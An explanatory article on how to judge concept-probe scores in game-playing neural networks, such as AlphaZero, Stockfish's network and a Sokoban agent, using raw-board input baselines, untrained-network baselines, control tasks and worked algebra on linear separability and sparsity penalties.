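# Baselines for concept probes in game-playing networks: raw board input, untrained networks and control tasks

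## What a concept probe measures and why its score needs a comparison

A concept probe is a small statistical model that predicts a human idea about a game position, such as which side has more material, from the numbers inside a neural network that plays the game. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has learned. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers at many points of a system. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used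 tools for analysing what neural networks represent.

A probe's score is hard to interpret because much of what it predicts may already be clear from the board alone.

### From a board to a prediction

In an example endgame with White to move, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e8, a knight on e5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The rook pins the knight, which can't legally move because that would expose the black king to the rook.

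The network receives the position as a board encoding, a stack of 8 by 8 grids of numbers called planes. Twelve planes record the pieces, one for each piece type on each side, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. The plane for White's rooks has a single 1, on e1. Ten pieces are on the board, so the twelve planes contain ten ones and 758 zeros. In the AlphaZero network of McGrath and colleagues, nine more planes record the number of repetitions, the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. The network usually also receives the piece and repetition planes of the seven preceding positions, for a total of 119 planes, or 7,616 numbers.

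Other networks arrange the same facts differently. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has 52 planes, including one that marks all of the mover's pieces, and it stores recent moves rather than recent boards. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design now used in Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine. The design replaces the stack of planes with 64 inputs, one per square, each of which still contains twelve numbers for the twelve possible pieces.

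AlphaZero's encoding then passes through 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each square, 16,384 in all, which are called the layer's activations. To compute them, the layer adds the result of two convolutions to the previous layer's activations and sets negative totals to zero. A convolution computes the new numbers for a square from that square and its eight neighbours, so information moves across the board one square at a time. Activations on e5 cannot depend on both the rook on e1 and the king on e8 until after four convolutions. After the last layer, one output gives a probability for every move and another estimates the result of the game. Training pushes these outputs towards the moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and the results of its games, without using any labels for pins or material.

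The labels come from outside the network. A concept is a function, fixed in advance, that gives every position a value, and these values are the labels. With the usual piece values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), the material balance in the example is +2 for White, eight points against six. The concept "a black piece is pinned to its king" has the value 1, meaning yes. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for features such as material, mobility and king safety. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

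To build a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs a large set of positions through it, records the activations z at one layer and computes the concept c for each position. For a concept with a range of values, the probe is a weighted sum plus a constant:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic probe squeezes the same sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

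g(z) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and the answer is yes when the probability exceeds one half. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the error on the training positions small. With n = 16,384 there is a danger that the weights will fit accidents of the sample. McGrath and colleagues, who had at most 100,000 training positions per concept, therefore added a penalty that grows with the absolute size of the weights and drives most of them to zero. They then scored each probe on positions from outside the training set. The concept values stay the same from layer to layer, and so does the fitting procedure. If the score rises between layer 2 and layer 10, the cause lies in the activations.

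### The scores, and the first thing to compare them with

For concepts with a range of values the usual score is r², the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the mean of the concept over the test positions. Suppose four positions have material balances of 2, 0, −3 and 1, and the probe predicts 1, 0, −2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances from the mean, which is 0, add up to 14. So r² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean gets a negative score.

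Accuracy, the percentage of right answers, is a natural score for yes-or-no concepts, but it can be misleading when the concept is rare. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) wanted to train versions of Stockfish's neural network without any examples of a given concept, such as one side having a queen and the other none, so they deleted every position in which the concept held. This removed less than 14% of the data even for the most frequent of their six concepts. A probe that ignores the network and always answers no would therefore be right more than 86% of the time.

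If exactly 14% of positions have the concept, then 140 of 1,000 do, and always answering "no" is right for the other 860, or 86%. A real probe that finds 100 of the 140 but wrongly flags 100 of the 860 also scores 86%, because it gets 100 + 760 = 860 answers right.

| Predictor | Accuracy on the 1,000 positions | Accuracy with both classes weighted equally | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 86% | 50% | 0.46 |
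| Probe | 86% | 80% | 0.75 |

The first comparison for any accuracy is therefore the majority-class baseline, the score from always guessing the most common answer. Researchers can also build this baseline into the score, for example by discarding positions from the larger class until yes and no are equally common, so that guessing gets 50%. McGrath and colleagues do this in their AlphaZero study and then report twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Pálsson and Björnsson report the accuracy without rescaling it, so a 0.75 in their results corresponds to a 0.5 in the AlphaZero study.

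The other way is to use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given class, precision is the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are right (100 of 200 for yes in the example), and recall is the fraction of the class that the probe finds (100 of 140). F1 is 0.59 here, and it is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 of all classes with equal weight, however rare. *Maia-2* (2024), a study of networks that imitate human chess players, uses it for yes-or-no concepts on an unbalanced test set. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses it for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its probes predict, for each square, from which direction the player will next step onto it, or in which direction a box will next leave it. For many squares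 the right answer is "never", so a probe that always answers "never" could look very accurate, but with five classes its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.2.

### Why the input already holds the answer

If a probe does better than always guessing the most common answer, the activations carry some information about the concept. This finding is weaker than it sounds because a concept is a function of the board position, which the network receives as input. If the input encoding includes everything the concept depends on, the information is present before the first layer processes it.

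The general statement is the data processing inequality. Write X for the encoding of a randomly drawn position, Z for the activations at some layer and C for the value of the concept. The network computes Z from X and nothing else, and it follows that

I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Take any method of predicting C from Z. Run the network first and the method second, and the two together predict C from X exactly as well. So the best possible predictor from the encoding is at least as good as the best possible predictor from any layer. In chess it is perfect, since the program that computed the labels is itself such a predictor. For a pin that occurs in half the positions, the encoding holds the full one bit, and the layers can preserve that bit or lose it. They cannot add to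 it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the point and give the extreme case of a function that turns every input into zero.

Layers can change how easily a simple method extracts the answer. In a variant of the example, Black has knights on both d5 and e5, White's rook stands on d1 or e1, and Black's king stands on d8 or e8, which gives four positions. The rook pins a knight only in the two positions where it shares a file with the king. A linear probe on the encoding of the current board has one weight for each rook square and one for each king square, and the other pieces contribute the same amount in every position. The probe's scores for the two positions with a pin have the same sum as its scores for the two without, because each pair uses each of the four weights once. No threshold can therefore have both pins above it and both other positions below it, even though the encoding completely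 determines the answer. If a later layer has an activation that is positive only when rook and king share a file, a probe on that layer needs only one weight.

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah in time. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) points out that the information about a label can fall with depth but never increase, while a linear probe's estimate of it may rise as the classes become easier to separate. When that happens, later layers have put the remaining information into a form that a weighted sum can use, without recovering any that was lost.

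A probe measures how easily a model of limited capacity can extract a concept from a network, an idea that theories of "usable information" make precise. The result depends on the probe's limits as well as the network, and also on how accessible the concept already was in the input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Alain and Bengio did not have to worry that a simple probe could get the answer from the input, since a linear classifier does poorly on the raw pixels of a photograph, but chess encodings list the pieces explicitly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning until one knows what simple inputs already predict and what the full input could predict at best. For a concept that an engine computes from the encoded position,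 the best possible score is always 1, so only the score from simple inputs remains to be measured.

### What to subtract

The input baseline is the score of a probe that takes the network's input instead of its activations. Comparing the two scores shows how much the network's processing adds. Suppose a probe reaches an r² of 0.80 at layer 10. If the same kind of probe reaches 0.78 on the input, the layers have made the concept barely more accessible. If it reaches 0.10, most of the concept's accessibility at layer 10 comes from the layers' processing. McGrath and colleagues fitted such probes to AlphaZero's input encoding. Bush and colleagues fitted them to the raw Sokoban board to check that their probes were not simply computing the player's future moves themselves.

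A higher probe score on the activations than on the input still isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. A network with random weights also turns AlphaZero's 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, combining neighbouring squares in nonlinear ways, and some of those combinations may happen to be just what a linear probe needs. The untrained-network baseline is the score of the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and it is used to measure what training adds. Pálsson and Björnsson describe it as a lower bound for interpreting the trained network's score.

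Neither baseline isolates the probe's own contribution. Probe capacity is the complexity of the functions a probe can learn, and a probe with enough capacity can memorise its labelled examples or learn to compute the concept by itself. A control task tests for this by making the labels or the boards meaningless and fitting the probe again. McGrath and colleagues, for example, replaced the concept with a random number for each position. Where the score is an accuracy, the probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both has low selectivity, and its accuracy on the real task may come more from the probe than from the network.

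## Concepts that can be read directly from the board encoding

A linear probe can read some chess concepts directly from the board encoding, without a game-playing network. It can compute the material balance exactly and classify without error whether the player to move has a queen. For other concepts, such as pins, no linear probe on the encoding is correct in every position. The input baseline is therefore much higher for some concepts than for others, and much of the difference can be predicted with a little algebra before fitting a probe.

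### Material as a weighted sum

Let x(p, s) be 1 if the player to move has a piece of type p on square s, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p, s) be the same for the opponent, and let v(p) be the usual value of the piece, from 9 for a queen down to 1 for a pawn, with 0 for a king. The material balance from the mover's side is

m = Σₚ v(p) · [Σₛ x(p, s) − Σₛ y(p, s)]

Each inner sum counts pieces by adding the 1s in a single plane. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of the input numbers. Entries in the mover's queen plane have weight +9, those in the opponent's queen plane have −9, and so on down to +1 and −1 for the pawns. All other inputs have weight 0. The Chessprogramming wiki uses the same sum of piece-count differences in its example of a simple evaluation function.

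Take a middlegame position with White to move. White has a king on g1, a queen on d1, a rook on e1, a bishop on c4, a knight on f3 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d8, rooks on a8 and f8, a bishop on e7 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Then

m = 9(1 − 1) + 5(1 − 2) + 3(1 − 1) + 3(1 − 0) + 1(4 − 3) = −1

White has 24 points and Black has 25. The same weights give the correct totals for every other chess position, so this probe has an r² of exactly 1 without any training, and no layer of any network can score higher.

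The material term in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation values a piece by its location as well as its type (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*). A linear probe can account for location because the encoding has a separate number for each square, so a knight on e5 can have a larger weight than a knight on a1. But Stockfish computes one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, then mixes the two according to how much material is left, which makes the term nonlinear. If an extra pawn is worth 0.8 with all the pieces on the board and 1.2 with almost none, no fixed weight for that pawn is right in both cases, though a weight of 1 is never far off. A linear probe on the input can therefore match the middlegame and endgame versions of the term exactly, but the mixed version only approximately.

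### Other concepts a weighted sum can and cannot compute

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe adds a threshold, which lets it detect a few more concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson used two very simple concepts in their 2024 study, with an encoding that has fixed planes for White and Black. "White has a queen on d1" depends on one input number. "White has a queen" depends on the 64 numbers in White's queen plane. Their sum is 0 without a queen and at least 1 with one, so a threshold of one half always gives the right answer.

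The bishop pair is nearly as easy. McGrath and colleagues define it as having both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. In ordinary positions a player with two bishops has one of each, so a probe can sum the mover's bishop plane and test whether the total exceeds 1.5. This rule fails only when a player has promoted a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour. No other weights can fix this. A mixed pair would have to score above the threshold, and two light-squared or two dark-squared bishops below it, but the mixed pair's score is the average of the other two.

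Other concepts fail in quite ordinary positions, and one argument covers most of them. It is the same one that ruled out a linear reading of the pin in the variant with two knights. Start from any position and choose two changes to the board that do not interfere with each other. A weighted sum responds to each change by the same amount whether or not the other has happened, so

g(neither) + g(both) = g(first only) + g(second only)

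If a concept is true after exactly one of the changes, and false after neither or both, no threshold can separate the cases.

"Only one side has a queen", another concept from Pálsson and Björnsson, has this form. If each side starts with a queen, the answer is no, removing either queen makes it yes, and removing both makes it no again. This function is called exclusive or. The signed difference in queens, by contrast, is a plain sum with the values +1, 0 and −1. Replacing "White has more queens, Black has more, or neither" with "one of them has more" therefore turns a concept that can be read directly from the input into one that can't, though the chess content hardly changes.

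The same two researchers invented "exactly five pawns on dark squares" as a concept that should be irrelevant to who is winning. The number of such pawns is a sum of input numbers, but the concept is true only when that sum is 5. If a position has four pawns on dark squares and two other dark squares are free, adding a pawn on either square makes the concept true, and adding pawns on both makes it false again.

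Mobility is roughly the number of safe squares the pieces can move to, and it depends on what stands in their way. A rook on e1 can reach e3 only if e2 is empty, so its contribution is the product of two inputs, one for a rook on e1 and one for an empty e2. More distant squares add more factors. A linear probe can only add weighted inputs, but it can still capture part of mobility. On an otherwise empty board, a knight has two moves from a corner and eight from the centre, which a separate weight for each square captures. Open positions also tend to have fewer pawns, which a linear probe can count. The input baseline for mobility should therefore fall between 0 and 1, and its value has to be measured by experiment. A pin requires three pieces on one line with only empty squares between them, and an attacker of the right type for that line, so a linear probe can capture very little of it.

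| Concept | How it depends on the encoding | Linear probe on the input |
|---|---|---|
| White queen on d1 | one number | exact |
| White has a queen | any of 64 numbers | exact |
| Piece counts and material balance | sum | exact |
| Bishop pair | count of at least two | exact in ordinary positions |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | count within a band | partial |
| Only one side has a queen | exclusive or | partial |
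| Mobility | sum of products along lines | partial |
| Piece pinned to its king | products along lines | partial |

A probe that only partly captures a concept can still score high. Suppose that half the positions in a test set have a queen on one side only, and that in the other half 70% have both queens and 30% have neither. A probe that counts the queens and predicts "yes" when the total is below 1.5 is right in every position with a single queen and in 70% of the rest, so its accuracy is 85%. This is 0.70 on the scale that McGrath and colleagues use, where guessing scores 0. For the dark-squared pawns, if 60% of the positions without the concept have fewer than five, a threshold of 4.5 gives 80%. Both probes rely on something that correlates with the concept in the sample, without computing the concept itself. An inseparability proof doesn't show how well such substitutes perform, so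 the baseline has to be measured on data, using the same positions as the probe it is meant to check.

The proofs also do not predict which concepts are easy to read from a trained network. Neither the queen concept nor the five-pawns concept is linearly separable in an encoding of single pieces, but when Pálsson and Björnsson probed the second layer of Stockfish's neural network for six concepts, accuracy was highest for the queen and lowest for the five pawns.

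### What McGrath and colleagues measured in AlphaZero

The largest set of results of this kind comes from the AlphaZero study. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, computed the concepts and activations for every position, and removed duplicates. For concepts with a range of values, they used 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for choosing the penalty and another 30,000 for the final score. For yes-or-no concepts, they used balanced training sets of between 50,363 and 100,000 positions, because some of these concepts are rare.

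They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. For every concept they fitted a separate probe to each layer of each copy, minimising

(g − c)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The second term is the L1 penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Its strength, λ, was 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01.

The scores for each concept form a surface over training time and depth, called a what–when–where plot. The edge at layer 0 is the input baseline, which stays the same throughout training, and the edge at training step 0 is the untrained-network baseline. The control, which used random numbers as labels, scored zero at every layer and training step.

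For many concepts, the scores from the input and from the untrained network are low, and they stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly with depth and level off at around layer 10 of 20. McGrath and colleagues conclude from the two low baselines that the later rise reflects changes in the network's computation, and that the concept was not simply predictable from the input. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, obtained similar results on open-source chess networks, so the findings extend beyond DeepMind's private network.

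Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, is most readable at layer 10 after a million steps. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.05% of the probe's errors there, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to allow for such captures, because the engine's search plays out exchanges before it evaluates. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network's evaluation is more useful if it includes the result. These errors come from a real difference between Stockfish's score and what AlphaZero's network computes.

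During training, Stockfish's score for threats first becomes easier to read from the network, then harder. The paper also defines its own mate-threat concept, which is whether the opponent could checkmate the playing side in one move. The probe score for this concept keeps rising through the whole depth of the network, well past the layers where most concepts level off. Mate depends on attacks along lines, the squares the king can flee to and every piece that could block or capture, so one would expect a rise in the later layers.

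Stockfish's material score becomes readable early in training, but after about 100,000 steps it becomes less readable from the later layers. Material still affects the network's evaluation, though. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the result from piece counts alone, and by 128,000 steps the formula's weights had settled near the usual piece values. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, judged games between copies of the network before seeing the other results, and found that its handling of material was crude at 16,000 steps and solid at 32,000. These findings are based on the network's moves and outputs, so they do not depend on how readable material was in the input.

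### The puzzle of the material difference

McGrath and colleagues call some of their concepts trivial to predict, and probe scores for these are almost no evidence about the effects of training. The probe can read each side's piece count from the input throughout training, but the difference between the two counts becomes readable only after training. This is strange, because if both counts are linearly decodable from the input, subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a linear probe for their difference.

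The paper attributes this to the sparsity penalty but doesn't quantify the effect. A calculation that is not from the paper shows how the penalty could cause it, assuming that labels are in pawn units and that the squared error is averaged over positions.

The exact readout of one side's material has a weight of 9 for queens, 5 for rooks, 3 for bishops and 3 for knights on each of the 64 squares, and a weight of 1 for pawns on the 48 squares where they can stand. These weights add up to 64 × 20 + 48 = 1,328. The readout of the material difference also needs the same weights with a minus sign on the opponent's planes, so its absolute weights add up to 2,656. Spreading a weight over the eight positions in AlphaZero's input does not lower this total. With the smallest penalty coefficient, 0.003, the penalty on the exact readout of the difference is 0.003 × 2,656, or about 8.

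With all its weights at zero, the probe predicts the mean, and its average squared error is the variance of the label. In most positions from human games, the two sides have nearly equal material, so this variance is small. If the material difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance is 4. The fitting procedure minimises the sum of the error and the penalty on the weights, so a probe that predicts perfectly but has a penalty of 8 scores worse than one with all its weights at zero, which has an error of 4 and no penalty.

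One side's total varies much more, because it falls from 39 points at the start to a few in the endgame. With a standard deviation of 8, its variance is 64. The exact readout adds a penalty of only 4, so it is clearly worthwhile. Trades take pieces from both sides, so the totals vary widely while their difference stays small.

The fitting procedure can also shrink the exact weights by a common factor k between 0 and 1. With V for the variance of the label and W for the total absolute weight of the exact readout, the penalised error is

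(1 − k)² · V + λ · k · W

This is smallest at k = 1 − λW/2V, or at k = 0 if that number is negative. The resulting r² is 1 − (λW/2V)² in the first case and 0 in the second.

| Label | Assumed standard deviation | r² at λ = 0.003 | r² at λ = 0.006 | r² at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side's material | 8 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Difference in material | 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Difference in material | 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 |
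| Difference in material | 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Plain piece counts, which give every piece except the kings a weight of 1, behave the same way. The readout of the difference between the two sides' counts has a total weight of 608. At the lightest penalty, the formula gives an r² of 0.17 for the difference if its standard deviation is 1, and more than 0.99 for one side's count with a standard deviation of 3.5.

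A fitted probe doesn't have to use the whole formula. It can keep only the weights that reduce the error most relative to the penalty they add, such as those for pawns. Reading the difference in pawns takes a total weight of 96, which adds a penalty of about 0.3. If pawns contribute 0.8 to the total variance of 4 and vary independently of the other pieces, the probe keeps most of their weight and reaches an r² of about 0.19. The penalty should therefore leave the input score for the material difference low but above zero.

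Training can change the penalty for reading out a concept. Suppose that some activation in a trained layer equals one tenth of the material difference. A single weight of 10 then reads out the difference exactly, for a penalty of 0.03. Training has taught the network to gather a sum over hundreds of inputs into one number, but the concept was linearly decodable from the start. The rise on the plot shows that the concept became easier to read out under this particular penalty. A low score at layer 0 therefore cannot by itself establish that a concept was absent from the input in linear form, although McGrath and colleagues infer this for many of their concepts. The inference is much safer for pins and mate threats, where the algebra rules out an exact linear readout, than for concepts that amount to counting.

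The result also depends on the labels' units. If the labels were in hundredths of a pawn, the weights and the penalty on them would be 100 times larger, but the variance would be 10,000 times larger, so the penalty would have little effect. The paper's own material concept uses the values 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9, which are in pawns, and neither the preprint nor its appendix mentions rescaling the probes' labels. Dividing every label by its standard deviation would not remove the puzzle, because with the standard deviations of 2 and 8 used above, the formula still gives 0 for the difference and 0.94 for one side's total.

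A similar effect may influence the input baseline for Stockfish's neural network. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, linear probes with a penalty on squared weights predicted Stockfish's hand-written terms from 100,000 positions. Every concept scored higher after the first layer than on the input. The score for "winnable", which scales down endgames that are hard to win, rose more than fourfold, while the score for "space" barely changed. The paper interprets the increases as a sign that the network is learning to represent the concepts. But a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so the linear part of a layer cannot make a concept linearly decodable if it wasn't already. The increases must come from the clipping that follows it or from the difficulty of fitting so many sparse inputs with limited data. The input and first-layer scores alone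 can't separate these causes.

Repeating the input probe with much lighter penalties would test whether sparsity lowers the score for the material difference. If it does, the score should rise towards 1. The heaviest penalty in the AlphaZero study is little more than three times the lightest. A later paper, *Playing Dumb* (2026), fits L1-penalised probes for 172 chess concepts to Maia-2, a network that imitates human players, and chooses the penalty for each concept from values that span a factor of 10,000.

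### When the labels and the board face different ways

There is another possible explanation, which also rests on reasoning and not on anything McGrath and colleagues propose. AlphaZero's encoding turns the board towards the side to move, so the first six planes hold the mover's pieces, whichever colour they are. Suppose that the labels were White's material minus Black's. Write t = +1 when White is to move and t = −1 when Black is. The label is then

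c = t · m

where m is the mover's balance. AlphaZero's input contains a plane for the side to move, so t and m are both linearly decodable, but their product is not. If the mover is two points ahead, the label is +2 with White to move and −2 with Black to move. If the mover is two points behind, the signs are reversed. This is exclusive or again, and if the four cases are equally common, the best linear probe has an r² of 0.

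The mismatch would reduce a probe's accuracy much less on the count for one side. White's total equals the average of the mover's and the opponent's totals, plus or minus half their difference. A linear probe can read the average but not the signed half-difference. With the standard deviations used above, White's total has a variance of 64, and the signed part contributes only 1, so the probe would reach an r² of about 0.98. Mismatched labels would therefore produce the same puzzling result as the sparsity penalty, in which a probe can read each side's count from the input but not the difference between them.

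A footnote in the preprint describes Stockfish's combined terms as White minus Black. This matches a 2022 copy of Stockfish's source code on Hugging Face, which prints material only as a single figure, White minus Black. But the preprint's list of Stockfish concepts calls the two sides "mine" and "opponent", and its list of custom concepts defines the material difference as mine minus the opponent's. For that concept, the label and the board use the same perspective, so the explanation fails.

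The preprint's descriptions of the Stockfish terms conflict, but another result in the published version helps settle whether the labels were from White's side or the mover's. McGrath and colleagues used the combined Stockfish terms to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result. That estimate is from the mover's side, which is why the mover's piece counts minus the opponent's predict it with sensible piece values. If Stockfish's material term had been White minus Black, it would have correlated positively with the estimate on White's turns and negatively on Black's, and its weight in the formula should have stayed near zero. The weight differed significantly from zero after only 2,000 training steps, so the labels must have been from the mover's side, at least in that analysis. A trained network would also gain little from computing White's advantage on every turn, so labels with the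 wrong orientation should have scored badly in the trained layers as well as at the input. The sparsity penalty therefore remains the better explanation for the low scores at the input.

Other researchers can still make this mistake, and its effects are worse in some networks. The encoding in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reflects the ranks and exchanges the colours when Black is to move, and it has no plane for the mover's actual colour. A position with White to move and its mirror image with Black to move therefore produce the same input, but their White-minus-Black labels have opposite signs. Because the input doesn't determine the sign, even a probe of unlimited capacity could only guess it from how common each case is. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which also takes its concepts from Stockfish 8 to study a chess network, avoids the problem by reversing the sign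 of material, imbalance, pawns and total score whenever Black is to move. The choice of labels also matters in Othello, where Garg found that a linear probe improved on simple move features with "mine or theirs" labels but not with black or white ones.

The input baseline can depend heavily on design decisions that have nothing to do with learning. In the same encoding from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, five of the 52 planes hold the mover's numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, each repeated on all 64 squares. A probe needs only one square from each plane to compute the mover's material, with weights of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. These weights add up to 21 instead of 1,328, so the lightest AlphaZero penalty on the exact readout would be 0.06 instead of 4.

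## How much of the raw board the baseline probe should see

McGrath and colleagues gave their network probes a whole layer of AlphaZero and their baseline probe the whole board encoding, so both covered the entire board. Other studies probe a network one square at a time. The researcher must then decide whether the baseline probe receives one square of the raw board, a patch around it, the whole board or hand-computed features, and whether that probe is linear.

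Any choice of baseline probe affects how the network compares with it. A probe with no limits could compute every engine concept from the position, so no network would beat it, while even a network that only copies information from one square to the next would easily beat a probe that receives almost nothing.

| Input to the baseline probe | What the comparison tests | When it flatters the network |
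|---|---|---|
| One square | whether the square's own contents predict the concept | when neighbouring squares also matter |
| Patch, linear probe | whether nearby pieces, each with a fixed weight, predict it | when distant pieces or combinations matter |
| Whole board, linear probe | whether any weighted sum of the input predicts it | when a simple nonlinear rule would do |
| Hand-made features | whether a known shortcut predicts it | when a better shortcut exists |
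| Whole board, nonlinear probe | whether a model can learn the concept from the board itself | when it has too little training data |

### One square of a Sokoban board

The Sokoban study of Bush and colleagues shows how much the field of view matters. Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a convolutional network with a memory. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. For each square, the probes predict the direction in which the agent will next step onto it ("agent approach direction") and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it ("box push direction"), or "never" if that won't happen. The labels come from letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

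A 1x1 probe receives the 32 numbers the network stores for a square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. A 3x3 probe also receives the numbers for the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained both on about 107,000 positions and tested them on about 26,000 from other levels. Their baseline probes receive the same squares of the raw observation, which has seven numbers per square, one for each thing the square can contain: a wall, bare floor, a box, the agent, an empty target, a box on a target or the agent on a target.

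Averaging the F1 scores that they report for the five answers gives these macro F1 scores:

| Concept | Squares the probe receives | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1x1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach direction | 3x3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | 1x1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push direction | 3x3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

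The 1x1 baseline is barely better than always predicting "never", which scores just under 0.2. A square has seven possible contents, so the baseline amounts to a list of seven fixed predictions, and a nonlinear probe could do no better. For both concepts, it never predicts "up", "down" or "left", and 27% of its "right" predictions are correct. It probably predicts "right" for every box that is not yet on a target. The agent will almost certainly push such a box, and the four directions are about equally common. The agent can only step onto the box's square by pushing the box in the same direction, which would explain why the percentage is the same for both concepts.

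A 1x1 probe on the network also receives a single square, but the activations there can depend on the whole board, because the network uses convolutions and also pools each layer's output over the board and feeds the result back to every square. If a network only copied the contents of the eight neighbours into each square's activations, a 1x1 probe on it would match the 3x3 baseline and score 0.46 for the agent's approach direction, twice the 1x1 baseline's score. Copying alone would therefore account for more than a third of the actual network's gain over the 1x1 baseline at layer 2.

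### Why a wider patch helps the baseline more

Going from one square to nine raises the baseline by 0.24 for the agent's direction and 0.27 for the box's, but raises the network scores by only 0.01 to 0.08. On the raw board, the neighbouring squares add a lot of information. For example, a wall directly to the left of a box stops the agent from pushing the box left, because the wall blocks it, or right, because the agent would have to stand where the wall is. A linear probe can use this by giving a wall on that square a negative weight for both left and right. The network has already combined such facts into the activations at the box's own square, so the neighbouring activations add little.

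Bush and colleagues also tried 5x5 and 7x7 patches, and again the baseline gained much more than the network probes. They take this as evidence that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network probes had less room to improve. Widening the patch from 1x1 to 3x3 closes 30% and 36% of the baseline's gap to a perfect score, and between 19% and 52% of the network probes' gap, depending on the layer and concept. The network probes' high 1x1 scores are better evidence, as is a result from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). That paper examined a similar agent without a probe and found individual channels whose activation at a square indicates that the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction.

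Even a 7x7 patch covers only 16 of the 64 squares when its centre is in a corner, and a box's route may cross the whole board. A linear probe on the whole board would still struggle with routes, as it would with mobility in chess, because a route is open only if every square along it is free. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues shows roughly how much a linear baseline could learn. Its first stages contain no nonlinearity, so together they compute one weighted sum over a 9x9 patch of the input, which marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets. The recurrent layers then extend the paths square by square. A linear baseline with a 9x9 patch could also learn to mark those first squares, but not to extend the paths.

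Bush and colleagues gave both probes the whole board for one set of concepts, the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead. The network probes had 10,240 weights and beat the baseline, but not by a large margin. The researchers concluded that the agent does not store its plan as a numbered list of actions. None of the additional probing experiments in their appendix uses an untrained agent. The closest is an experiment on copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, in which most of the rise in probe scores happens early.

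A baseline on the current board has another weakness when the agent has a memory. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that its DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time to improve its plan. The board is the same before and after the circle, but the agent's future moves and some of the labels are different, so a probe that receives only the current board can't be right both times. Part of the network's advantage over the baseline may therefore come from memory. Giving the baseline earlier boards would not fully remove this advantage unless the baseline could also reproduce the agent's computation.

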